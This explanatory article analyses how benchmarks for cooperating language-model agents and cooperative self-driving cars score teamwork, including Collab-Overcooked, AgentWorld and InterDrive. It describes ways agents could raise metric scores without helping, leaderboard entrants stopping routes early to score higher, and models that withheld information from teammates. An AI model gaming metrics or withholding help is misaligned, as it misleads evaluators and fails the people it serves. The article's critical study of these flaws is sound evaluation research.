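The estimate could be wrong in either direction. A real cook might be slower, since three actions per connection is a minimum, but a good cook could be faster by starting a second dish while the blender was running. Still, the estimate suggests that one efficient cook could earn most of the score that GPT-4 earned with two agents. Sun and colleagues' objection that one agent could have finished the job applies here, and only a single-agent control could show how much of the score depends on having a team.

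Scores from different games aren't comparable either. Gong and colleagues also tested MindAgent in Minecraft, a building game, where two agents had to hunt animals, cook the meat in a furnace and put it in a chest. MindAgent scored 0.581, below the 0.673 average in CuisineWorld. But the tasks and how fast orders arrived had both changed, so the lower score doesn't show that GPT-4 was worse at directing agents in Minecraft.

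### Adding a person

In one experiment, Gong and colleagues recruited 12 people to play level 3. Each person played alone, with one, two or three agents directed by the language model, and with agents that chose random legal actions. The order of these conditions varied at random. The game advanced one step whenever the player submitted a move, so nobody needed quick reactions.

People completed a larger share of orders with the language-model agents than they did alone (p < 0.001). They also enjoyed the game more (p = 0.0126) and felt more productive (p = 0.0104). The success rate rose slightly with more agents, but neither two agents (p = 0.774) nor three (p = 0.231) did significantly better than one. The 2024 version states that the researchers could not confirm their hypothesis that more agents would make people more productive. With only 12 participants, the researchers could easily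 have missed a modest benefit.

The experiment with human players comes closer to testing cooperation than the main experiment, because the planner had to work around someone whose moves it didn't choose. Comparing those games with people playing alone doesn't isolate that ability, since a helper also adds another worker. The random agents were included to help separate the two effects, but the comparison the paper reports is only that people found the language-model agents more predictable than the random ones (p < 0.001).

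The players also said they often felt sidelined and less involved when there were more agents in the kitchen. CoS doesn't measure this, and the share of completed orders can rise while the human player does less and less.

### Newer models in the same role

GPT-4 and Claude-2 are long out of date, and later studies in which newer models manage a kitchen have tended to use other measures. *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reused CuisineWorld with teams of one to six agents, but measured completed orders and the cost of running the models. Nobody can convert its results into CoS without the number of failed orders at each pace.

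Their results with central planners still help show what drives the score. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the planner, completed orders rose from 49 with two agents to 66 with three, 85 with four and 98 with six. With GPT-4o, the figures were 37, 33, 48 and 40. The agents had the same abilities in both cases, so the benefit of adding agents depended largely on the planner's model. GPT-4o's results vary too much to tell which team size suited it best.

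A slow team and an unreliable team would both show up in CoS as a number of expired orders. In *ParaCook*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured speed and reliability separately. They asked one model to plan for one to three agents in a kitchen, and recorded how often the team completed every dish in an order and how long the successful runs took. Success rates fell as the team grew. Successful runs became much faster with a second agent but hardly any faster with a third, which often had to wait because each kitchen had only two stations of each type.

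The best model in those tests, GPT-5, succeeded 65% of the time when it produced a plan directly. Asking it to reason through the intermediate steps raised this to 73%. People also tried a smaller set of the tasks and never failed. Zhang and colleagues then removed the kitchen and gave the models only a list of subtasks, with their durations and required order. GPT-5 produced a valid schedule every time, and its schedules were only about 2% slower than the best possible.

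GPT-5 could therefore divide up the work almost perfectly, and most of its failures in the kitchen came from turning a schedule into correct moves, which required tracking details such as where the plates were and which station was free. GPT-4 performed far worse without error messages, which suggests that it had similar trouble in CuisineWorld. A planner can get a low CoS because it gave a job to the wrong agent or because it lost track of an object in the kitchen.

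## Can a benchmark measure who helped?

MindAgent's collaboration score, like the joint return, doesn't show who did the work. Process measures are meant to show this by crediting particular steps. Researchers have chosen those steps by writing out the correct ones in advance, by asking a language model which actions led to success, and by working out from the game's rules when one player's action made another's possible.

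### A kitchen split in two

Collab-Overcooked takes the first approach. Sun and colleagues divided the Overcooked-AI kitchen between two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice has the ingredients, the dishes, a chopping board and a blender, while Bob has the pot, the oven and the serving hatch. They share only a counter. Both receive a description of the whole kitchen, but only Bob's prompt contains the recipe.

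To make baked pumpkin soup, Alice has to fetch a pumpkin, cut it up and put the slices on the counter. Bob bakes the slices, boils them, pours the soup into a dish Alice supplied, and serves it. The reference trajectory, a list of actions that completes the task correctly, has seven actions for Alice and nine for Bob. Since Alice has no recipe, Bob has to ask for each thing it needs. Bob writes a message in English and a formal request, such as "request('cut(chopping_board0)')". Alice then writes its own plan. If the plan contains an impossible action, the simulator returns an error message and the model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

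Forced collaboration, in which neither agent can complete the task alone, rules out free riding, as in Overcooked-AI's Forced Coordination layout. But it also makes a single-agent control pointless, because one agent in half a kitchen always scores zero. And the test can't show whether an agent would help when the task didn't require it.

The 30 tasks come in six levels of five. The level depends on how many actions one agent has to carry out for the other, from two at level 1 to 17 or 19 at level 6 (two tables in the paper disagree). Tasks within a level follow the same steps with different ingredients, in case a model handles some ingredients better than others. Each team gets 1.5 times the shortest possible completion time.

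### Marking actions against a list

The trajectory efficiency score (TES) compares one agent's actions with its reference trajectory. Let $m$ be the number of actions in the reference, $n$ the number the agent actually took, and $D$ the number of reference actions it completed in order, counting from the first. Then

$$\mathrm{TES} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,D}{m+\beta^2 n}$$

If a task has several reference trajectories, the agent gets the score for whichever fits best. The score is a weighted harmonic mean of $D/m$, the share of the job completed, and $D/n$, the share of the agent's actions that were useful. $\beta$ sets the balance between them. Sun and colleagues used 0.95, which puts about 53% of the weight on completing the job and 47% on avoiding waste.

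Suppose the reference has five actions. An agent that completes all five but also takes three useless ones gets

$$\frac{1.9025 \times 5}{5 + 0.9025 \times 8} = \frac{9.5125}{12.22} \approx 0.78$$

An agent that does the first four without any waste and then stops gets

$$\frac{1.9025 \times 4}{5 + 0.9025 \times 4} = \frac{7.61}{8.61} \approx 0.88$$

The agent that didn't finish scores higher, even if the missing fifth action was putting the pumpkin slices on the counter. Without that action, Bob never receives the slices and no soup gets made.

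| What the agent did | TES |
|---|---|
| All five actions, no waste | 1.00 |
| All five, one wasted | 0.91 |
| First four, no waste | 0.88 |
| All five, two wasted | 0.84 |
| All five, three wasted | 0.78 |

Two wasted actions are enough to make a finished job score lower than an unfinished one. A smaller $\beta$ would reduce the problem, but $\beta$ would have to be below about 0.65 to rank the finished run with three wasted actions above the unfinished one. Wasted actions would then lower the score much less.

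The score also depends strictly on order, because $D$ stops growing at the first reference action the agent misses. Sun and colleagues give the example of an agent that fetches tofu, puts it on the board and cuts it, but then picks up an egg instead of the chopped tofu and puts the egg on the counter. ROUGE-L, a standard measure of how closely two sequences match, would score this 0.8, because "put the object on the counter" appears in both lists. TES gives 0.6, which is more sensible because putting an egg on the counter doesn't help Bob.

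### From actions to requests

Sun and colleagues score a single request or reply by how much it changes the trajectory efficiency score (TES), and they call this change the incremental TES. A positive change means the new action moved the task forward. For example, an agent that has done the first three of five actions without waste has a TES of 0.74. The correct fourth action would raise it to 0.88, a change of +0.14, while a useless action would lower it to 0.66, a change of −0.08.

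The benchmark's three summary measures follow from this. Progress completeness is the average of the two agents' TES at the end of the run. Initiating capability is the share of the required collaborations in which one agent made a request that would move its partner forward:

$$\text{initiating capability} = \frac{\text{requests with a positive incremental score}}{\text{collaborations the task requires}}$$

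Responding capability uses the same formula for the partner's replies. An agent can't improve its initiating capability by keeping quiet, because a request it never makes still counts in the denominator.

A request can contain several actions, and the measure only checks whether the overall change in TES is positive. In the five-action example, a request for the correct fourth action plus one useless action would raise the TES from 0.74 to 0.80, so it would count as a full success despite the useless action. But a request that comes too early counts as a failure, even if it would have been useful later.

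Sun and colleagues' case studies show how this works in conversations between agents running DeepSeek-V3. In one, Bob asked Alice to cut a pumpkin but left out putting it on the chopping board first. Alice added the missing step and the pumpkin got cut. Bob's request counted as a failure and Alice's reply as a success, which seems fair. In a similar case with an eggplant, Alice copied Bob's incomplete request, and both counted as failures.

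In a third, less clear-cut case, Bob correctly asked for sliced cauliflower, and Alice's written analysis repeated the request accurately. But in its plan, Alice wrote "dispenser" where the game expects "ingredient_dispenser", so the plan couldn't run and the reply counted as a failure. An agent that ignored the request would have received the same mark. Responding capability therefore depends partly on using the exact object names, which is part of using the program but has little to do with helping.

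### Ten models and ten people

The first version of the paper, from February 2025, compares ten models. Each model made ten attempts at each of the five tasks in a level, so each success rate is out of 50 runs. The table gives success rate first and progress completeness second, both as percentages.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
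| GPT-4o | 94 / 86 | 86 / 85 | 68 / 77 | 34 / 44 | 2 / 29 | 4 / 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88 / 78 | 76 / 72 | 56 / 67 | 22 / 50 | 4 / 30 | 6 / 33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 / 75 | 42 / 63 | 22 / 55 | 6 / 45 | 0 / 30 | 0 / 18 |
| o1-mini | 70 / 74 | 2 / 36 | 0 / 34 | 0 / 25 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 13 |

GPT-4o completed 47 of 50 runs at level 1 but only 2 of 50 at level 6. The drop is too steep to be explained only by longer tasks having more chances to fail. Each level 1 dish needs two actions on the partner's behalf, so a 94% success rate means GPT-4o got each action right about 97% of the time. If it had been equally reliable at level 6, it would have finished more than half the dishes.

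At level 4, a different model ranks first on each measure. GPT-4o completed 34% of runs and Llama 3.1 70B only 6%, but Llama had slightly higher progress completeness (45.0 versus 44.4), and DeepSeek-V3 beat both with 50.0. This is to be expected, since progress completeness can rate a tidy unfinished run above a messy finished one. Completion rate is the better measure for choosing a model that has to finish the meal.

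These models and their scores are long out of date. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that doesn't appear in the ten-model table, did best overall but used 18.6 times as much text as GPT-4o. Its scores also fell markedly at the harder levels. The published version from November 2025 covers 13 models, and Sun and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, that the models understand the goal well but are poor at actively collaborating and adapting as the task goes on.

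People had much less trouble. Sun and colleagues recruited ten volunteers in five pairs and gave each pair two random tasks from every level. The participants saw the same information as the models in a more user-friendly layout and had ten seconds per step to think and talk. Their performance stayed high at all six levels. The comparison may slightly favor the people, because each pair played 12 games and could get used to the kitchen, while the agents began each game with an empty action history. Still, the results show that two cooperative people can manage the level 6 tasks.

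### Why were requests worse than replies?

Most of the models with at least 14 billion parameters scored higher on responding than on initiating. Sun and colleagues attribute this to developers training language models to follow instructions, since a request from Bob is an instruction.

The kitchen task probably contributes too. Bob has to read the recipe, work out how far the team has got, decide which steps it can't do, and turn them into exact actions. Alice often only has to copy the actions Bob wrote out, so the two measures compare a hard job with an easier one. They would separate the skills better if the same agent had to do both jobs with equally difficult steps.

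In a follow-up experiment, Sun and colleagues used the part of the level 3 recipes in which Bob has to request five actions in a row: pick up the ingredient, put it in the utensil, cut or stir it, pick it up again, and put it on the counter. They tested each model 100 times on each action, with 20 trials in each of five situations. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B both did well on the first action. On later ones, they increasingly asked for something too early or asked again for something already done. Llama made these mistakes more often.

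The original recipe described all five actions in a single line, "cut a pumpkin into slices", so the models might have had trouble working out the details. The researchers rewrote it with each action as a separate numbered step, but the decline remained. When they then moved the step under test to the start of the recipe, the decline largely disappeared. For instance, a recipe might begin with putting a pepper on the chopping board and only later mention picking the pepper up.

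The models therefore had trouble with keeping their place in the list rather than with asking for a pepper to be cut. A cook working alone also has to keep their place, so a low score for initiating capability is only partly evidence of poor cooperation.

Sun and colleagues also examined attention, the weights that determine how strongly each part of a prompt influences the model's output. Bob's requests succeeded more often when the model put more weight on the rules for collaborating, and failed more often when it concentrated on the recipe. Alice's replies tended to fail when the model gave too much weight to Bob's instructions and too little to the state of the kitchen. The researchers then took two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 and adjusted the weights by hand to resemble those in successful cases. They report improvements of 35% to 64% on previously failed cases, with little effect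 on those that had succeeded. They take this as evidence that misplaced attention causes many of the failures. But the adjustment also gives the model a strong hint about which part of the prompt matters, and the model may still lose track of that part without it.

### The problem of listing every correct answer

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on being able to list the correct trajectories. They think this is possible in their kitchen because the recipes are short and follow a fixed order. In a more complicated world, they could list only some good trajectories, and the scores would be biased against teams that found others.

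Something similar can happen even with the pumpkin soup. The paper lists one reference trajectory, in which Alice prepares the pumpkin and then fetches the dish. If she instead fetches the dish first and leaves it on the counter, she still takes the same seven actions, and Bob can still serve the soup, perhaps a little later. But the score credits only the five pumpkin actions, because the two dish actions came too early, so Alice's TES is 5/7, or 0.71. If Bob's first request was for the dish, that request also counts as a failure. Some penalty is reasonable, since the reference is meant to be the fastest route and Bob has to wait for the pumpkin, but fetching the dish early is a different mistake from forgetting it.

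They also mention cost, because each call to the model needs a prompt of about 2,000 tokens (short chunks of text) and the process measures need a lot of interaction data. Their agent program has only simple memory and reflection, so a better one might get higher scores from the same models. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) changes the kitchen task so that either agent can finish it alone, and finds high success rates but also redundant actions and unanswered requests.

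### Tracing success backwards

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from the result, so it needs no reference trajectories. The benchmark is set in an online role-playing game with forests, mines, monsters and workshops. It has 100 tasks written by people and 100 variations generated by a language model. Teams of 3 to 20 agents have 25 to 55 rounds to finish. Each agent sees only its own surroundings and can learn what the others are doing only through chat. One tool call covers a whole job, such as walking to a tree and chopping it, so controlling movement takes the agents little effort.

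The tasks divide skills and materials among the agents so that none should be able to finish alone. In one task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have to make a magic staff, which takes five sticks and a bead. The lumberjack supplies the logs, and the wizard has the bead. A short program checks at the end whether anyone is holding a staff.

Shu and colleagues' measure, causal collaboration effectiveness, is the share of all actions that contributed to success. A language model, GPT-4.1, acts as the judge. It first picks out the final actions that achieved the goal, such as crafting the staff. It then goes back one round at a time and marks any action that helped make an already marked action possible. If $C$ is the set of marked actions and $T$ the set of all actions, then

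$$\text{causal collaboration effectiveness} = \frac{|C|}{|T|}$$

In one successful run of the staff task, the judge marked 12 of 27 actions, for a score of 0.44. Every failed run scores 0.

In many tasks, even a faultless team can't score 1. Every agent must call a tool in every round, and the wizard's turns count toward the total even while it waits for the sticks it needs to craft a staff. A long production line with one worker at each stage will score lower than a task in which everyone can work at once, however well the workers cooperate.

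The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 52% of the main tasks and scored 0.320, an average that includes a zero for each of its 48 failures. Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of its actions contributed to success, but they also report that 60.9% of its actions contributed in the successful runs. DeepSeek R1-70B failed 80 of 100 tasks, and about 62% of its actions contributed in the other 20, so its score of 0.125 doesn't mean that it wasted nearly 88% of its effort.

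### Does the judge matter?

A measure that depends on a language model's judgments needs checking, and Shu and colleagues checked theirs in two ways. First, one person independently labelled 84 actions, and the labels matched GPT-4.1's on 69 of them (82%). Second, the researchers repeated the whole calculation with Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-4 Maverick as judges. The four main models stayed in the same order each time, and no score changed by more than about 0.05.

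That agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because most of the score is the success rate, which doesn't depend on the judge. Dividing each model's score by its success rate leaves roughly the share of useful actions in successful runs.

| Model | Tasks completed | Judge: GPT-4.1 | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4 | Judge: Llama-4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.615 | **0.650** | 0.635 |
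| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | **0.653** | 0.536 | 0.631 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.572 | 0.614 | 0.622 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.625 | 0.520 | **0.735** |

Each judge ranks a different model first for how little effort its successful teams wasted. One judge ranks DeepSeek R1-70B last and another ranks it first. Some of this could be noise, because DeepSeek's figures rest on only 20 successful tasks and the models succeeded on different tasks. But the judges disagree even though they assessed the same runs. Shu and colleagues' claim that Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most efficient when it succeeded is true only with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

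The measure can still detect large differences. Muse-Glimmer-30B, which the researchers tested in addition to the four main models, completed 38% of tasks, slightly more than GPT-5 Mini, but scored only 0.128 to GPT-5 Mini's 0.206. About a third of its actions in successful runs contributed. The gap is too large to be explained by the choice of judge.

The judge is also instructed to count any action that was "even somewhat helpful". Shu and colleagues therefore call the score an upper bound on the share of useful actions. That makes sense for a successful run but not for the average over all runs, because agents in failed runs presumably also took some useful actions and got no credit for them. Collab-Overcooked has the opposite problem, since a team can score well for a dish it never served.

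The formula also counts contributions that don't help another agent. If the lumberjack walks to a tree and then chops it, the walk gets credit for enabling the chopping, even though the same agent did both. The judge's links show when one agent enabled another, but the formula doesn't count those links separately. Shu and colleagues define a per-agent version, the share of each agent's own actions that contributed, which would reveal when a team relied on one member, but it doesn't measure who benefited either.

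Some of the benchmark's other results are more informative about cooperation than the headline score. Shu and colleagues sorted 61 faulty messages from Gemini 3 Flash teams and found that 23 were out of date or redundant, such as asking for sticks after the wizard had already made the staff. Bob's repeated requests in Collab-Overcooked were much the same mistake. When the researchers turned off chat, the success rate was 22.9%. It was 17.6% when they gave the silent agents a plan written by people, possibly because the agents couldn't change the plan when something went wrong. (Those percentages suggest a subset of about 35 tasks, and ordinary teams completed 54.3% of a subset of that size.) Most of these tasks therefore seem to need communication, but more than a fifth didn't.

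### Counting handovers from the rules

In 2025, Biswas and colleagues developed a measure of interdependence that needs neither a judge nor a reference trajectory. They describe each action in Overcooked by what must be true before it and what becomes true after it, using STRIPS, a notation long used in automated planning. To pick up an onion from a counter, for example, a cook needs empty hands and an onion on the counter. If the other cook put the onion there, picking it up depended on that cook's action.

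Their measure counts such a pair of actions when it helps the team towards its goal. For example, it counts when one cook puts down an onion and the other drops it into the pot, but not when nobody picks the onion up or the same cook takes it back. Since each pair has a giver and a receiver, the measure can show who helped whom. It also shows when an agent ignored a partner's offer.

More handovers do not necessarily mean better teamwork. In Counter Circuit, the COLE pair made over five times as many handovers as the HSP pair but served no more soup, so it is hard to say it cooperated better in any way that affected the result. In a kitchen where one cook can do everything, handovers may just be a different style of working. The count is more informative in kitchens where the cooks have to depend on each other, which fits the much stronger correlation with reward that Biswas and colleagues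 found there.

The count also misses cooperation without a handover, such as when a cook steps out of a corridor to let a partner through or leaves the nearer pot for the partner. The method needs a complete description of what each action requires and changes. This is easy to write for handling onions, but if agents help by explaining or warning, someone would also have to decide what a message changes.

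### Getting a good score without helping

A team that optimized for any of these measures could raise its score without becoming more useful.

| Measure | What earns credit | What it misses | An easy way to raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress completeness | Reference actions done in order, with little waste | Whether anyone served the dish; good routes not on the list | Do the certain steps and stop |
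| Initiating capability | Requests that would move the partner forward | Useful requests made early; why a request failed | Add extra actions to a request and hope that one is right |
| Responding capability | Replies that move the task forward | A correct intention spoiled by a wrong name | Copy the request exactly, if the partner is reliable |
| Causal collaboration effectiveness | Actions that contributed to a success | Everything in failed runs; who benefited | Send messages that sound helpful |
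| Handover count | One cook's action enabling the other's | Keeping out of the way; dividing the work | Pass an onion that the first cook could have used |

Some of these tricks have limits. Stopping early would ruin the success rate that Sun and colleagues report alongside progress completeness. Chatting may not work so well on the AgentWorld judge either. GPT-5 Mini sent 44 messages per task, compared with 11 for Gemini 3 Flash, but it had the smallest share of useful actions of the four main models when GPT-4.1 was the judge. Pointless handovers take time, which lowers the reward. All of these measures are safer to use with an outcome measure than alone.

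They also share a problem that's harder to fix. Whether an agent helped depends on what would have happened without it. If Alice brings an onion that Bob was about to fetch just as quickly, all of these methods can give Alice credit, even though the soup would have been ready at the same time without her help. A log records only the game that was played, so someone has to run the version without her help to compare the two.

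*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) comes closer to measuring who helped by automating one side of the communication between agents. Agents in its game are told to maximize the group's revenue. They need pieces of information that others hold, and can ask for and send them at no cost. If code sends information whenever an agent asks for it, for example, a reluctant partner can't be the reason for a poor result. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several of the more capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Collab-Overcooked's measure of responding capability would not distinguish such an agent from one that misspelled "ingredient_dispenser", because both would score low.

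## How is cooperative driving scored?

Driving benchmarks score the outcome, which is how far the cars got and what they hit on the way. They mostly don't score who helped whom.

Many of these tests run in CARLA, a simulator of streets, traffic and car sensors. A car under test receives simulated camera images and other sensor readings, and sends back steering, throttle and brake commands. The tests are closed-loop, so each car's commands change what it and any other cars under test face next. If one car brakes hard in a junction, the car behind has to react, and a car waiting to turn may lose its gap.

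### From distance and collisions to one number

CARLA's developers also run a public leaderboard for single self-driving cars, and cooperative benchmarks have borrowed its scoring. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* defines three measures for each route $i$. Route completion, $R_i$, is the percentage of the route that the car covers. The infraction score, $P_i$, starts at 1, and each offence multiplies it by a fixed factor $p_j$: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. The driving score, $D_i$, is the product of the two. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of offences of type $j$, then

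$$D_i = R_i \times P_i, \qquad P_i = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_{ij}}$$

A car that covers 80% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one stop sign has an infraction score of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and a driving score of 38.4 out of 100.

The overall driving score is the average over all routes. It generally differs from average route completion times average infraction score, as the CARLA page warns, because it matters whether the crashes and the stalls happen in the same runs. Here are two imaginary teams with two runs each:

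| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 100 × 0.6 = 60 | 20 × 1.0 = 20 | 40 |
| Team B | 100 × 1.0 = 100 | 20 × 0.6 = 12 | 56 |

Both teams average 60% route completion and an infraction score of 0.8, which multiply to 48, but neither team scores 48. Team A went wrong in both runs, while team B had one perfect run and one very bad one. The difference is the covariance, which is positive when low completion and collisions tend to occur together:

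$$\overline{D} = \overline{R}\,\overline{P} + \mathrm{cov}(R, P)$$

### Ninety-two conflicts

InterDrive, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies these measures to groups of cars. It has ten types of scenario: four ways of crossing a junction, four ways of merging into one lane, and two in which cars travelling side by side have to change lanes through each other's paths. The scenarios are based on a US government list of situations that typically come before crashes. Varying the routes, the obstacles and the number of test cars (two to eight) gives 92 tasks. Half have no other traffic, and half add road users such as pedestrians and cyclists.

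Route completion here is the share of the total planned distance that the test cars covered, and the infraction score falls when they collide. InterDrive also reports a success rate, the share of tasks with a full driving score. A full score requires every car to arrive without crashing, so one collision among eight cars fails the task.

The whole group of cars shares one driving score, like the joint return in Overcooked-AI. A car that waits its turn and a car that pushes through get the same score if both arrive undamaged.

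### How CoLMDriver's cars reach an agreement

CoLMDriver, the system Liu and colleagues built alongside the benchmark, runs two processes in each car. The fast one reads the sensors, plots a short series of points on the road and steers towards them, updating five times per simulated second. The slow one decides what the car should try to do, such as turn left at low speed. A model that reads both images and text makes this decision alone unless the car expects a conflict, in which case the cars negotiate.

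The program first decides which cars should talk to each other. Cars within 70 meters of each other broadcast the points they plan to drive through. The program links any two cars whose plans might conflict and groups cars that are connected by these links. If A conflicts with B and B with C, all three negotiate together, even if A and C don't conflict. The program also merges groups that overlap with earlier ones, so a car doesn't keep switching between discussions with different partners.

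The cars in a group take turns to speak. Each uses Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model. The model receives the car's speed and intention, the other cars' broadcasts and the conversation so far. Each message can announce an action, make a request or reply to one.

After each round of conversation, a critic running on one randomly chosen car assesses the result. A language model condenses the conversation into one intention per car, and each car's fast planner works out the path it would take. Ordinary formulas score these paths for safety and efficiency. The language model also scores consensus, meaning whether every car is willing to carry out the plan. Any criticism goes into the prompts for the next round, with at most three rounds in total. In one example with three merging cars, the first plan was too slow, and the second was faster and still safe.

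The fast planner keeps each car moving throughout, and takes up the negotiated intentions when they arrive.

Liu and colleagues report that the critic's scores rose steadily from round to round when the cars received its feedback, and fluctuated at random when they didn't. This is weak evidence on its own because the critic was scoring plans that followed its advice, so the driving score is a more independent check.

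### Four tasks out of 46

The main results come from the 46 tasks without extra traffic. UniAD, TCP and LMDrive control each car separately, and LMDrive uses a language model to do so. CoDriving's cars share what they perceive. The "traffic rules" method, which Liu and colleagues wrote for comparison, uses fixed rules to decide the order in which cars go.

| Method | Driving score | Route completion (%) | Infraction score | Success rate |
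|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 35.17 | 88.30 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| LMDrive | 48.83 | 58.02 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| TCP | 73.68 | 90.54 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| CoDriving | 74.13 | 96.31 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Traffic rules | 78.38 | 91.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| CoLMDriver | 88.53 | 94.05 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

CoLMDriver has the best driving score by about ten points. Liu and colleagues describe its success rate as 11% higher than existing approaches, which is a relative increase, from 0.72 to 0.80. CoLMDriver, which uses negotiation, completed 37 of 46 tasks, compared with 33 for the fixed-rule method. With the extra traffic, it completed 29, compared with 26. The total difference is seven tasks out of 92, which is only about one standard error if the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, so it could easily be luck.

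The advantage looks even narrower when the results are split by type of scenario. At junctions, both methods succeeded in 72% of tasks. In merging, CoLMDriver succeeded in 92% and the rules in 90%. The only clear difference was in lane changes, where CoLMDriver succeeded in 50% and the rules in 25%. The printed rates imply that this category has just eight tasks, so CoLMDriver succeeded in four and the rules in two.

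CoLMDriver's figures are also inconsistent. The success rates fit a split of 18 junction tasks, 20 merges and 8 lane changes. Weighting the category driving scores by those numbers reproduces the printed total for every other method, but for CoLMDriver it gives 85.1 instead of 88.53. Its category success rates also imply about 35 successes instead of 37. The total and the category scores may come from different runs. If 85.1 is right, CoLMDriver still comes first, but its lead over the traffic rules falls from ten points to under seven.

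### Safe because nobody moved

Liu and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that tests what each part of a system contributes. They started with no negotiation and added one part at a time.

| Version | Driving score | Route completion (%) | Infraction score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negotiation | 47.64 | 96.43 | 0.485 | 0.130 |
| Negotiation, no grouping | 9.33 | 10.37 | 0.935 | 0 |
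| With grouping | 77.29 | 95.22 | 0.784 | 0.652 |
| With safety and efficiency feedback | 83.46 | 91.93 | 0.860 | 0.739 |
| With consensus feedback (full system) | 88.53 | 94.05 | 0.903 | 0.804 |

Negotiation without grouping produced the best infraction score but by far the worst driving, because the cars kept stopping and covered only about a tenth of their routes. The version with no negotiation covered the most distance, at 96%, but had so many collisions that it succeeded in just 13% of tasks. If the benchmark had scored only collisions or only distance, one of these two versions would have won.

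The infraction score also doesn't account for how far the cars drove. The version without grouping lost 0.065 over 10% of the distance, while the full system lost 0.097 over 94%. Per unit of distance, the version without grouping lost about six times as much.

LMDrive shows a similar pattern in the lane-change tasks, with an infraction score of 0.95, 29.7% route completion and no successes. Liu and colleagues attribute its interrupted runs to mutual yielding, in which each car waits for the other. Yielding is careful driving by the usual standards and would be the right choice if the other car went, but the run fails when both cars do it. UniAD has the opposite problem in the same tasks, with 90.6% route completion and an infraction score of 0.12. Multiplying the two measures gives both systems a low driving score, 27.96 for LMDrive and 12.19 for UniAD.

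Stalling and crashing can lead to almost the same overall score. Over all 46 tasks, LMDrive scored 48.83 and CoLMDriver without negotiation scored 47.64, but LMDrive's cars tended to stall, while CoLMDriver's tended to crash. These problems need different fixes, so it helps to read the two components alongside their product.

### What is a collision worth?

Multiplication also determines how safety is weighed against progress. Each vehicle collision multiplies the score by 0.60, so one crash lowers it as much as leaving the last 40% of the route undriven. *CoLMIN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes failed runs that illustrate this. One run covered the whole route with one collision and scored 60. Two others timed out without an infraction. The first got two-thirds of the way and scored 66.3, while the second timed out almost at once and scored 3.99. Ranking a stalled car above one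 that has crashed seems reasonable, but the size of the gap depends on a coefficient that someone chose.

Entrants to the single-car leaderboard exploited this by stopping partway through a route. CARLA's organizers reported that this was often the best way to get a high score, because driving on risked further penalties. Suppose a car hits another vehicle once in every 20% of its route. If it stops after 40%, it has had two collisions and scores 40 × 0.36 = 14.4. If it finishes, it has had five and scores 100 × 0.078 = 7.8.

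The organizers changed the formula in March 2025. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the new infraction score as

$$P_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j\, n_{ij}}$$

where $c_j$ is 0.70 for a collision with a vehicle and 1.0 for one with a pedestrian. The same car now scores 16.7 if it stops at 40% and 22.2 if it finishes. A car that crashes at a steady rate always gains by continuing, although each crash still lowers its score. The new rules also penalize driving much more slowly than nearby traffic.

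InterDrive runs on an older version of CARLA, and the failed runs that Huang and colleagues list use the old factors of 0.6 and 0.8. Its scores therefore aren't comparable with those on the current leaderboard, and a system tuned to maximize them could in principle learn to stop early. The success rate guards against this because a car that stops early always fails the task.

The benchmark in *Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving* adds measures of efficiency and smoothness, which a passenger would notice but the driving score leaves out. It also records how much data the vehicles and roadside equipment exchange.

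### Time to think

The main InterDrive tests don't include the time the models take to run. Liu and colleagues repeated the merging tasks with these delays included, running the models on an RTX 3090, a graphics card made for home computers. CoLMDriver's driving score fell by 6.62% but stayed above 90. TCP, which has no language model and runs faster than the simulation, improved slightly.

The small drop supports the design with two processes, because a car that had to wait for its language model would get no new commands in the meantime. But merging was CoLMDriver's easiest category, with a driving score of 98.27 before the delays, compared with 59.21 in lane changes. The test doesn't show how much a late agreement lowers the score where the cars have less room to recover.

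Huang and colleagues found that negotiations took an average of 9.51 seconds with their method and 8.06 seconds with their baseline. At 30 km/h, a car travels about 79 meters in 9.51 seconds, which is further than the 70 meters over which CoLMDriver's cars communicate, so some conflicts will be over before the cars finish negotiating.

### CoLMIN: several plans per round

CoLMIN, published in September 2026, keeps CoLMDriver's low-level controller but has each car propose several plans per negotiation round instead of one. Huang and colleagues argue that when each car proposes only one plan, two cars can get stuck defending incompatible plans. An evaluator scores each combined plan, with weights of 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for consensus and 0.2 for efficiency, and accepts one that scores at least 0.85. If none does within three rounds, the cars use the best plan found. When negotiation runs long,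 another model checks the history for cars that keep repeating a bad proposal.

| | CoLMDriver | CoLMIN |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score, no extra traffic | 88.53 | 90.12 |
| Success rate, no extra traffic | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Driving score, extra traffic | 77.09 | 78.93 |
| Success rate, extra traffic | 0.63 | 0.67 |

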